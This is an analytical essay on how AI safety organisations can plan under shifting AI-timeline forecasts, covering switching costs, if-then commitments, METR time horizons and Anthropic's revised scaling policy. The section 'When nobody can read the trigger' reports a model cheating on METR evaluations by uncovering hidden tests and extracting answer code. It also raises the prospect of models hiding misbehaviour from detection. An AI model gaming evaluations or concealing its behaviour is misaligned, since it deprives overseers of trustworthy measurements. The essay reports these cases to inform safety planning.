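| Size of the next revision | Gain from switching now | Gain from waiting | Lead needed to switch now |
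|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 12 points | 4 | 7 | 16 |

If the next revision is 12 points, the lead will become either 22 or −2. In the first case, the institute switches and gains 16. In the second, it stays with the course and avoids losing 6 points by switching to a programme that is no longer better. The average gain is 8, or 7 after the loss from waiting. By the same reasoning, an institute already doing urgent work should go back to the course only if the course were 16 points ahead. When the revisions are smaller, the band shrinks to 8 points on each side.

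A planner who sees larger revisions to timeline forecasts should usually demand more evidence before changing course, even though large revisions make people feel they must act. Two institutes with the same forecast can also be right to run different programmes, if they started with different ones and the forecast is in the range where neither should switch.

This lets her use quarterly timeline updates without following every one. She should compare each new forecast with the one behind her present plan, because four six-month revisions in the same direction add up to two years. Suppose she had chosen a plan in April 2025 based on Kokotajlo's median of 2028. With a band of two years on each side, she would have switched in January 2026, when his median reached December 2030, and ignored the partial reversal in April. She would probably have switched back after the November forecast, judging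 by the middle of his group's range. With a band of three years, she would not have switched at all. The change in years is only a rough proxy for how much better one programme has become than the other, which is what matters.

Dixit's result depends on the kind of uncertainty. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a later theoretical paper, confirms that the band tends to widen as switching becomes more expensive. But it also shows that the effect of greater volatility depends on the process that generates it, and that longer-lasting shocks make well-established firms more likely to leave. A planner should respond sooner to a change that will probably last than to one that will probably fade.

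Research may be an exception to the rule about being slow to stop. *‘Reverse Hysteresis’* (Weeds, 1999) models a firm whose research has unpredictable results. The firm still needs a high expected return to begin, but it can be right to abandon the work quickly as prospects worsen, sometimes while it still expects a profit. Much AI safety work is research of this kind, so the band is not proof that an institute should continue a project whose prospects are worsening.

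### When the deadline may come before the next update

Unlike a firm in Dixit's model, an institute that waits too long may not get another chance. Suppose its emergency measures take six months to prepare. If it waits one quarter before switching to them, they will be ready in nine months instead of six, and AI could arrive in between.

In the case with 12-point revisions, waiting was better by 3 points. Suppose that if AI arrived in that gap, an institute that had switched at once would be 44 points better off than one that waited, after subtracting the cost of switching. Switching now is then the better choice if the chance of arrival in the gap is above about 6%.

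Forecasters disagree about whether the chance is that high. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance of arrival before 2028. That is roughly 8–14% a quarter if spread evenly, so a planner who accepted it should stop waiting for updates. Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance within five years, which is about 1% a quarter. A planner who accepted his forecast could wait for the next update.

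The choice may also expire before transformative AI arrives. The essay *Timelines to what* proposes that people define timelines by when the most important decisions will be made, instead of by when AI will reach a certain level of ability. If governments settled the rules for AI in 2027, an institute that hoped to shape those rules would have to act by then even if transformative AI came in 2035.

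### Whether it is easier to start with urgent work

So far, we have assumed that each programme ties up the whole institute. If the institute can instead start one programme and switch when the signal comes, it doesn't have to wait idly, and the order of the programmes matters. Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that switching from short-timeline to long-timeline work is easier than the reverse. There is time to stop and plan something new if AI turns out to be far off, but someone who has spent years on a slow project may have no time to change if it is close.

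The scores in the waiting example fit this claim. Before switching costs, an institute that starts with urgent work scores 70 if AI arrives early. If AI arrives late and the institute moves to building, it scores 80, for an average of 75. An institute that starts with building scores 50 if AI arrives early and 90 if it arrives late, for an average of 70.

But that result assumes that starting late lowers the score for building by only 10 points. Delaney concedes that some long-term work, such as growing a community, has to happen in sequence and cannot be rushed at the end. Some treaties may also have to happen in sequence, because governments have to agree on a problem before they negotiate, and negotiate before they can inspect anything. If building that starts late scores 65 instead of 80, doing urgent work first averages 67.5, and the institute should start with building.

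Starting late is especially harmful for efforts that grow. A movement that doubles in size every two years and starts four years late will always be a quarter of the size it would otherwise have been. In his Forethought essay, Ord gives the example of Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage donations to people in the poorest countries. More than 10,000 people had joined by 2026. A group founded in a hurry in 2025 might have had more money, but it could not have bought 16 years of members recruiting other members.

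Long-term work can also leave people better prepared for urgent work, which weakens the asymmetry further. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* describes a future in which companies don't automate AI research until 2045. The AI safety community would have another 20 years to improve its strategy and gather resources, although it might struggle to spend those resources well.

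The asymmetry therefore applies to work that a team can start at any time, such as writing guidance or testing a new model, but not to most fields and movements. Delaney still thinks the reasons for favouring short timelines are slightly stronger overall, and suggests planning for the date by which there is a 30% chance of arrival, while calling this very simplistic.

### If the uncertainty does not clear up in time

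Ord thinks we are very unlikely to resolve the uncertainty about AI's arrival until it is upon us, when only crude, hurried responses will still be possible. In his view, a government that waits for certainty is in effect choosing those responses now. The last row of the waiting table describes this case, in which a clear signal comes too late to be useful.

His argument is strongest against waiting for certainty. Partial news can still be valuable, since in his example a signal that is wrong more than a quarter of the time is good enough. After METR's November report, for instance, some forecasters thought a major milestone might be about a year away. If they were right, that was enough warning for measures that take a few months, but not for a three-year course.

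*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents an economic model of how society should adopt a technology while learning how dangerous it is. The technology speeds up economic growth but may turn out to have very harmful uses, and if it does, some of the industries that have adopted it will be unable to give it up. Each year without a disaster makes a disaster seem less likely, so society should gradually let more industries adopt it, starting with those where it could do the least harm.

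In the paper's numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is, the danger takes 20 years on average to appear, and half of the industries using the technology are then unable to abandon it. The best path to full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society should adopt a more productive technology more slowly because the harm it could do grows with its abilities. Faster growth also makes the distant future matter more relative to the present, so a few years' delay loses relatively little. The result reverses if the possible harm is smaller than the technology's output. Private firms in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the harm. A government could improve the outcome by keeping the technology out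 of the most dangerous industries until the risk looks low enough.

The model fits short timelines poorly. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls from 20% to about 8%, but after three years it is still nearly 18%. A society with only three years would learn little by waiting. The model also requires the economy to grow more slowly than the rate at which people discount the future, which is 4% in the example. This rules out the explosive growth that some people expect from AI. The model also assumes that the technology improves at the same pace however few industries use it, so it covers slowing the use of AI but not slowing its development.

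Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns equally fast whether or not anyone adopts the technology. They acknowledge that early use might teach people about its dangers, in which case trying it in a few industries first could be better.

### Building the means to slow AI before deciding to use them

A regulator in such a model can hold a technology back at any time. Nobody yet has a reliable way to hold back AI development across companies and countries. Building one would give governments an option they don't have now, without committing them to use it.

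*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes the basic case that safety work takes time, even if AI does most of it. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI might become able to design its own successors sooner than most institutions are prepared for. The company thought the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared the present situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

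The following month, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a request for the US government to help build tools for slowing AI if that ever becomes necessary. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) stresses that the statement asks for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous could therefore all sign it.

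Suppose a brake costs 3 points to build and would save 40 if used at the right moment. It is worth building if the chance that governments will both need it and manage to use it is above 7.5%. If the agreement behind it would hold only half the time, the chance of needing it must exceed 15%. A revised forecast could change these chances a good deal without changing the decision. But the brake has to exist before the danger does, and if the monitoring equipment took a year or two to prepare, as in *AI 2040*, a government that waited until it was sure it needed a brake might get one too late.

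The hardest part is that no company can create this option alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view among AI leaders that a slowdown might soon be needed but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. Anthropic said it would slow down only if other leading developers verifiably did the same, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does*. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* says this would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each with a way to check on the others. It also warns that such an agreement will get harder to reach over time.

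The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) disputes that AI which improves its own software will become autonomous and all-powerful. Someone who agrees with the paper will put the chance of needing a brake much lower, perhaps below the break-even point.

A brake could also do harm, whereas an option in Fisher's model can't have negative value because its owner can always decline to use it. A government might use a brake to protect a favoured company or punish a rival. Even the possibility of new rules can discourage investment. Gans (2024) cites research that found a 35% fall in patents on medical implants after a potential extension of product liability law.

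One country could do some of the preparation by itself, without an international agreement. *Radical Optionality* proposes that governments quickly build up their capacity to regulate AI without creating large barriers to innovation. They would require companies to report on their most advanced systems, learn to handle that information securely and protect employees who report dangers. The country's officials would then be more likely to notice a reason to slow down, but they would still need other governments' cooperation to slow developers abroad.

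## Triggers in place of dates

A trigger is an observable event that sets off a response agreed in advance. A household that plans to replace its boiler when it first fails an inspection, rather than in 2031, doesn't have to rethink the plan if the plumber changes his estimate of how long the boiler will last. Similarly, an AI company could promise to guard its models more closely once they can help a novice build a weapon, whether that happens in 2027 or 2040.

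Scenario planners also watch for early signs, but planners who use triggers commit in advance to a response, so they don't have to argue about it when the news arrives. The main weakness is that the response may take too long. If a family orders a new boiler only when the old one fails, and delivery takes six weeks, a failure in January will leave them without heat for much of the winter.

### Adaptive pathways

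Dutch water planners have one of the most developed versions of this idea. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) applied it to the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies large parts of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. Because nobody knew how much the climate, farming and population would change over the century, they asked at what point each possible measure would stop meeting the target, such as no more than one water shortage in ten years. They call this point the measure's tipping point. The date when it is reached is the measure's sell-by date, which differs between scenarios.

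The result looks like a metro map. Each measure is a line that ends at its tipping point, with stations where planners can switch to another measure. Better management of the existing system might be enough until the 2030s, a small rise in the lake's level until the 2050s, and a large rise beyond 2100. The plan also lists signposts to monitor, such as the area of farmland and the crops on it, and the values that should trigger a switch. Some work starts at once to keep later measures possible. For example, the government could control building around the lake so that it can still raise the water level in 2080.

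The researchers first estimated that the existing plan would be good enough for about 30 years, but while they were working, newer model results suggested about 50. The change would have forced them to rewrite a plan with a construction date in it, but not a rule to switch to another option when the lake stops meeting the target.

The case was an illustration with many simplifying assumptions, and most of the sell-by dates came from expert judgement. It shows that planners can draw such a map, but it doesn't show that they do better with one. Haasnoot and colleagues also point out that most measures take time to put in place, so planners have to act before the sell-by date. They add that some signals are hard to detect. Peak river flows, for example, vary so much from year to year that a change in the climate may take a long time to show.

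The lead times can be very long. After a disastrous flood, the Dutch needed about half a century to strengthen their dikes and build storm barriers, according to ClimateChangePost. But the sea rises slowly enough that planners have decades of warning.

### If-then commitments

In AI policy, plans of this kind are called if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with METR in 2023, explained it in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024). A company or regulator names a dangerous capability and promises that if a model has it, certain safeguards will be in place. If the safeguards are not ready, the company delays releasing the model or stops developing it.

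*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) suggests six capabilities that might be worth preparing for. Its main example is a model that could talk a determined person through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The person might have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, and the model's help would give them a chance of success above 10%. A company with such a model could release it only if people like this reliably failed to get that help from it, and could store it only where terrorists were very unlikely to be able to steal it.

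People who disagree about timelines can support the same trigger-based commitment. Someone who expects the dangerous model next year thinks the commitment will soon produce important safeguards, while someone who expects the model in 2050 thinks the commitment will require little more than regular testing. Kokotajlo's median moved by more than two years in 2025 and partly back in 2026, and neither shift required anyone to rewrite such a commitment.

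But Karnofsky also wants companies to use their commitments for planning. A company that expects the dangerous model in a certain number of years can work out how many security staff to hire by then. Its hiring plan then depends on a date, even though its commitment doesn't include one.

He also acknowledged that if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. He warned that if dangerous capabilities came within a few years, the science of testing for them might not be ready.

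By 2024 three leading companies had published detailed policies along these lines.

| Company | Its triggers | What the 2024 policy required |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High and Critical risk levels | No release of a model still rated High after safeguards, and no further development of one still rated Critical |
| Anthropic | AI Safety Levels (ASLs) | Stricter security and protection against misuse at each level, with a pause if they weren't ready |
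| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels | Safeguards chosen case by case, with a pause or extra protection if they weren't ready |

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have adopted such a framework since Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have also drawn on these frameworks.

### Whether the trigger leaves enough time

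A trigger works only if the time between it and the moment the safeguard has to be working is longer than the lead time. For AI, both moments are usually defined by levels of AI ability, so the time between them depends on how fast AI improves.

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of that speed. METR gives models software tasks and measures each task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out that the time horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself can keep running.

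Suppose a company decides that it will need a new safeguard when the horizon reaches 40 hours (a working week) and that it will start building the safeguard when the horizon reaches 8 hours (a working day). The horizon grows fivefold between those two points, which is 2.3 doublings (log₂ 5), so the company has 2.3 times the horizon's doubling time to build the safeguard. The next table assumes that the safeguard takes a year to build.

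| Time for the horizon to double | Time from 8 to 40 hours | The safeguard is |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 16 months | 4 months early |
| 5.5 months | 13 months | just in time |
| 4.5 months | 10 months | almost 2 months late |
| 4 months | 9 months | almost 3 months late |
| 89 days | under 7 months | over 5 months late |

All of these speeds come from real estimates. Seven months is roughly METR's figure for 2019 to 2025. *Time Horizon 1.1*, a METR post from January 2026, gives 89 days for the period since 2024. The other three come from AI Futures Project, whose median estimate was 5.5 months at the start of 2026. By April, Kokotajlo had cut his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Within a quarter, a company that trusted the group would have gone from expecting its safeguard just in time to expecting it late, with no change to the text of its commitment.

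A company that plans around a trigger can carry on as before if forecasters move a date because they now think the need arises higher on the scale, or because they expect a delay before the trigger. But if they move the date because AI is improving faster, the company has less time than it thought. Faster progress was one of the main reasons for the revisions in 2026.

Estimates of the task length at which a safeguard becomes necessary can also change. Before April, Kokotajlo thought that AI would have to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time before a company could stop using human programmers. He then cut this to one-year tasks because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removed about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new estimate of the doubling time. In the example, if the safeguard turned out to be necessary at 20 hours instead of 40, it would be ready too late even at the slowest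 speed in the table.

Time horizons also jump from one model to the next. METR's January table listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes. The next Opus model, 4.6, reached about 11 hours, according to the comparison in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A company testing only those two models would have found the first well below the 8-hour trigger and the second about half a doubling above it. At a doubling time of four months, the company would have lost about two of its nine months before it began.

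### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's cybersecurity levels give an example of two triggers in quick succession. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, according to the model's system card. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level. If OpenAI had waited for the first trigger to start building a safeguard for the second, and the safeguard took a year to build, it would have finished about five months late.

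The gap between the two abilities may have been longer or shorter than seven months. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex the High rating as a precaution, so the model may not quite have reached that level. OpenAI also had some warning before September. On 7 August it said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, as Reuters reported, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls.

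The levels did lead to action. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after rating it Critical, but the released version refuses advanced hacking requests, and the company planned to give only a small group of testers access to its full cyber abilities. OpenAI could put these restrictions in place within weeks. A response that depended on a new kind of secure data centre, or on thousands of other organisations repairing their software, would have needed to start long before February.

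### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had implied that the company would pause development and release if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge.

Anthropic (2026) reports that telling whether a model had crossed its thresholds was much harder than the company had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

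Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. But an ambiguous threshold persuades few people, and governments were more interested in economic growth and competition. One company might also be unable to build some of the later safeguards alone. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that nobody can currently secure a model against the most capable attackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

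Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds the argument that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, mention another problem with the old policy. Anthropic judged for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a crossing could have forced a very expensive pause, so it had an incentive to find that the model had not crossed.

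Williams and Freund's first reaction to the change was still fairly negative. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a convincing warning, whereas a report in which Anthropic admits a high risk and then defends the release would attract much less attention. Some people have also lost trust in the company because it let them believe the pledge was binding, although the policy contained an escape clause. Other developers may weaken their own promises without offering anything in return. Williams and Freund also argue that if the problem is competition, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

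They became more positive after a closer look. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and think an honest policy is better than a promise the company would break. Anthropic kept its existing protections and must now publish a risk report every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally. But it still sets most of its own goals and grades its own progress.

The company's leaders thought they might well cross the next thresholds within two years. Someone who worked on the new version saw no plausible way to secure models against state-backed thieves by then. Without a pause or a drastic slowdown, the lead time was longer than the time available. The company would have had to start much earlier or get help it could not count on, and better tests would not have changed that.

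The case also shows that a plan built on triggers can still change. Anthropic did not have to update any dates in its policy, but it still issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Other organisations that relied on its pledge to pause had to change their plans, just as they would after a revised forecast.

### When nobody can read the trigger

The time horizon is also hard to measure, which became obvious in June 2026. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and caught it cheating more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In some tasks, Sol used its practice submissions to uncover hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating.

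| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | – |

A company that planned to start work on a safeguard at 8 hours and needed it working by 40 hours could not have known whether either threshold had been reached. METR's usual method suggests that the 8-hour threshold had probably been passed, but its interval runs from below 8 hours to 40. Under either of the other methods, the best estimate implied that the safeguard should already have been working.

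METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It used other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for AI that improves itself. That was sensible, but it meant an extrapolation helped settle whether a model had reached a trigger. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR says the review did not alter its conclusions.

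Better behaviour from the next model would solve only part of the problem. According to The Decoder, just five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection take a person 16 hours or more, so the collection could not reliably show that a model had reached 40 hours. METR needs longer tasks, which take a long time to write and test.

Triggers based on bad behaviour may also fail if models learn to hide it. A company that had promised to act when it caught a model deceiving people might then see no reason to act. METR found it reassuring that Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learnt to avoid detection.

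It is no easier to tell when a model has crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's policy sets that threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, but the estimate was very uncertain and covered the company as a whole, not the speedup one model could cause.

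### Earlier triggers, margins and preparation

The simplest remedy is to set the trigger earlier. The table below shows how early it must be for a safeguard to be ready when the horizon reaches 40 hours.

| Lead time | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 27 hours | 20 hours | 16 hours |
| 1 year | 12 hours | 5 hours | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 3 years | 1 hour 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 30 seconds |

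Suppose a safeguard takes a year to build, and a company wants it ready in time even if AI improves at the fastest speed. The company would set its trigger for starting work at 2 hours 20 minutes. If AI then improved at the slowest speed, the safeguard would be ready about 17 months before anyone needed it. Starting that early may be a reasonable precaution, provided that the safeguard doesn't go out of date in the meantime.

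At a doubling time of four months, an institute would have to start its three-year training course when AI could do only five-minute tasks in order to finish by the time AI could do a week's work. METR's January table puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. Hardly anyone would have accepted a five-minute horizon as a sign that AI would soon do a week's work, so in practice such a course has to start without a trigger.

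Anthropic accepts that it might make sense to add thresholds for automated research that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards. Yet version 3.0 of its policy removed one such threshold, for a model that could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. The old policy required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks from such a model to an acceptable level.

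Another remedy is to act when a model might have reached the trigger, without waiting for proof. Karnofsky calls this a buffer. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it introduced its ASL-3 safeguards while still unsure whether its models required them, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.3-Codex. Evaluators can also build in a margin. METR's earlier finding on GPT-5 also covered small improvements on that model, so METR could rely on it in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model that preceded GPT-5.3-Codex, and did not have to start again with each release.

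A buffer is easiest to accept when the response it triggers is modest. Anthropic could risk introducing the ASL-3 safeguards unnecessarily because it managed to do so at a reasonable cost. A company that has to stop developing its main product at the first inconclusive test result will look for reasons to doubt the test. It would do better to respond modestly to early, uncertain signs and keep drastic measures for stronger evidence.

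Companies can also do part of the work before the trigger. If eight months of a year-long project could be done early, only four would remain after it, which is short enough for every speed in the first table of doubling times. Anthropic did something like this for ASL-3. The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes the company as saying that its security and safety teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time.

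The company still has to decide when to begin the early work, and it can reasonably wait longer if it expects the 40-hour model in 2040 than if it expects it next year. But less now depends on the forecast. If the forecast is too early, the company has some trained staff and a half-built safeguard sooner than it needed them. If it is too late, the trigger can still start the remaining work, but that work will take eight months longer to finish.

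## Spreading effort across early and late arrival

A three-year training course has to start long before any trigger could justify it, so some people must begin slow work now while others prepare for AI that arrives much sooner. One person can rarely do both well, but a field of several hundred people can have plenty working on each.

Suppose half of a field's effort goes to Sprint, the emergency measures, and half to Build, the slow training of researchers. If each half achieves half of what the whole field could have achieved on that plan, the field scores 37.5 for early arrival, 45 for middle and 55 for late. Its worst regret is 35, close to the Mixed plan's 30, even though each person works on only one plan. An institute that chose between the plans by tossing a coin would have the same average scores, but if AI arrived early it would score either 70 or 5, while the divided field would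 be certain to score 37.5.

This arithmetic assumes that results are proportional to effort. If so, spreading effort never gives the highest expected score. On a forecast of 30% early, 40% middle and 30% late, Build averages 48.5 and the split 45.75, so the only reason to split is to guard against the forecast being wrong. But the first people to work on a problem usually take the most promising projects, so half the effort may achieve more than half the result. On the same forecast, the split averages more than Build if half the effort achieves more than about 53% of the full result.

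Halving the effort on a plan can also cut its results by more than half. If a monitoring system needs 40 engineers, 20 may produce nothing. A field too small to staff plans for both early and late arrival should therefore choose one.

### Ord's case for keeping slow projects

In his Forethought essay, Ord recommends hedging against early arrival by giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He urges governments, civil society and academics to hedge more. He suspects specialists in AI risk have gone further and may be betting on early arrival, though he admits it is hard to know everything they are working on.

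Ord's main example of slow work is writing a book. He hesitated to start *The Precipice*, his book about threats to humanity's future, because he thought AGI might be too close. He had enough time, and many people who work on those threats have told him it inspired them. He then assumed it was too late to write another, which he now thinks was probably a mistake. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within the five years a book needs, so a new book keeps 80% of the expected value it would have if AI were certain to come later.

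The book loses more value under a shorter forecast. Kokotajlo's median forecast in March 2026 was 2030, which would remove at least half of the book's value. Someone whose book would do three times as much good as her next-best project should still write it under either forecast. Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce benefits, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

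Ord's calculation is deliberately simple. It treats a book finished after transformative AI arrives as worthless, although people may still face important decisions then. It also counts a book as fully valuable even if it has only a few months to influence anyone. Ord adds that AI safety probably has fewer people working on it now than it will have later, which makes direct work today more valuable. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

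### Dividing the work by role

A research note that Forethought published in January 2026 compares how much good the same effort would do if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is. Preventing an AI takeover does more good if the future afterward goes well, so Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill each estimated how well it would go. They multiplied their guesses at the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting people with good enough values in charge, and having those people reflect well. In the table, 1 is the best achievable future.

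| Full automation of AI research | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

MacAskill is far more pessimistic, but both rate 2035 highest, about 30–50% above 2027 and 55–90% above 2045. They rate 2027 lower mainly because a sudden advance could let a few people seize power, and 2045 lower mainly because authoritarian governments such as China's would have more influence by then.

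Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would manage this, and should focus on early dates. They advise funders to focus on dates closer to 2035, because a field with little time to hire and train people could not use tens of billions of dollars well. They tentatively favour dates around 2045 for work on improving the future if humanity avoids a takeover.

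They call the note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. Taylor describes several of her inputs as "illegible guesses". One reader objected that the note hardly explains why the United States would lose its lead, though it mentions that China might learn to make advanced chips and could expand its industry faster.

Even with weak numbers, dividing the work by role has an advantage when forecasts keep changing. A new median forecast doesn't change who has money or who has ten years' experience in AI policy, so it gives most people no reason to switch roles.

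The work can also be divided by period. *Timelines to what*, a post on Coefficient Giving's blog, starts from a rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, of what share of the most important decisions about AI will fall in each period. It then multiplies each share by how much difference one person's work could make then.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Multiplier | Adjusted share |
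|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% |

The case for the multipliers is that fewer people will be helping if AI comes early, and that today's workers already know which companies and politicians they would have to influence. But the figures come from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and the writer concedes that they may be totally wrong. The share before 2029 is 44% with these multipliers, about 32% with multipliers of 2 and ½, and 15% with none. A funder using this method could therefore change its plans as much by rethinking the multipliers as by adopting a new forecast.

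### How fast to spend

A funder also has to decide how much to save for later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money the effective altruism community has set aside for AI risk. Each year, the funder can spend on safety research, spend on influence over AI developers, or invest the money. As research and influence accumulate, the chance that AGI goes well rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The model finds the spending plan that gives the highest chance of success across the funder's distribution of AGI arrival dates.

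The table gives the approximate share of capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean a 25%, 10% or 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived at the start.

| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

If the problem is hard, moving the median from 2040 to 2030 more than quadruples the best rate of spending. When the date is distant, the funder does better to save until it can afford enough work to reach the steep part of the curve, but a near date leaves no time for that. A funder that believed the problem was hard and adjusted its spending to each new median would switch between saving its money and spending a third of it in a year.

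Cook and Corlouer also looked for a single spending rate to keep regardless of what happened. When they varied nearly all the inputs at random, the best fixed rate was 4–6% a year, though they warn that they ran few samples. They estimated that the community was spending at most 3% a year at the time.

A later extension of the model estimated how much a funder gains by adjusting its spending when its timelines change. A funder that went from near certainty in a forecast with a median of 2039 to near certainty in one with a median of 2027, and changed its spending to match, raised its chance of success by roughly 35–40%. The opposite change raised it by 20%. But a shift of less than ten percentage points in the funder's confidence in either forecast made little or no difference to the value of its plan, which suggests that a funder can ignore most quarterly updates.

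The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook set some of his estimates after five minutes' thought. It leaves out safety research funded by others, which the two consider its biggest weakness. It also assumes that spending can't delay AGI. Its budget, like its dates, was uncertain, because over half of the $32.3 billion in wealth it was based on belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed within weeks of publication.

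### When everyone revises together

A mix of specialists protects a field only if they don't all switch plans at once. Suppose five institutes start on Sprint and five on Build, and all ten follow the same changing forecast, each choosing the plan with the higher expected score. When the chance of early arrival jumps to 60%, the five Build institutes close their courses and switch to Sprint. When it drops to 10%, all ten switch to Build. The field repeats Ben's mistake on a larger scale, and for months at a time nobody prepares for one of the possible dates.

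The next table shows how this affects the field's expected score if half the effort on a plan achieves about 71% of the full result (a square-root rule).

| Chance of early, middle and late arrival | Everyone follows the forecast | Half on each plan throughout | Best possible split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 48.5 | 64.7 | 64.8 (44% on Sprint) |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 56 | 58.7 | 62.2 (81% on Sprint) |
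| 10%, 30%, 60% | 69.5 | 71.1 | 76.1 (17% on Sprint) |

The field should shift effort in response to the news, but it should always keep some effort on both plans. Equal shares beat following the forecast in every row, even before counting switching costs. This advantage depends on diminishing returns. If results were proportional to effort, following the forecast would score higher in every row unless switching costs cancelled the gain.

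Real forecasts do seem to come from a small circle. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a 2022 essay, suggests that nearly everything people believed about timelines came from about ten people, and that the writer's friends were drifting towards the same dates without good reason. In a survey that October, 91 readers of two online forums named the people they relied on most for timelines. They named themselves and Ajeya Cotra each at least twice as often as anyone else. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical, and some may have exaggerated their independence.

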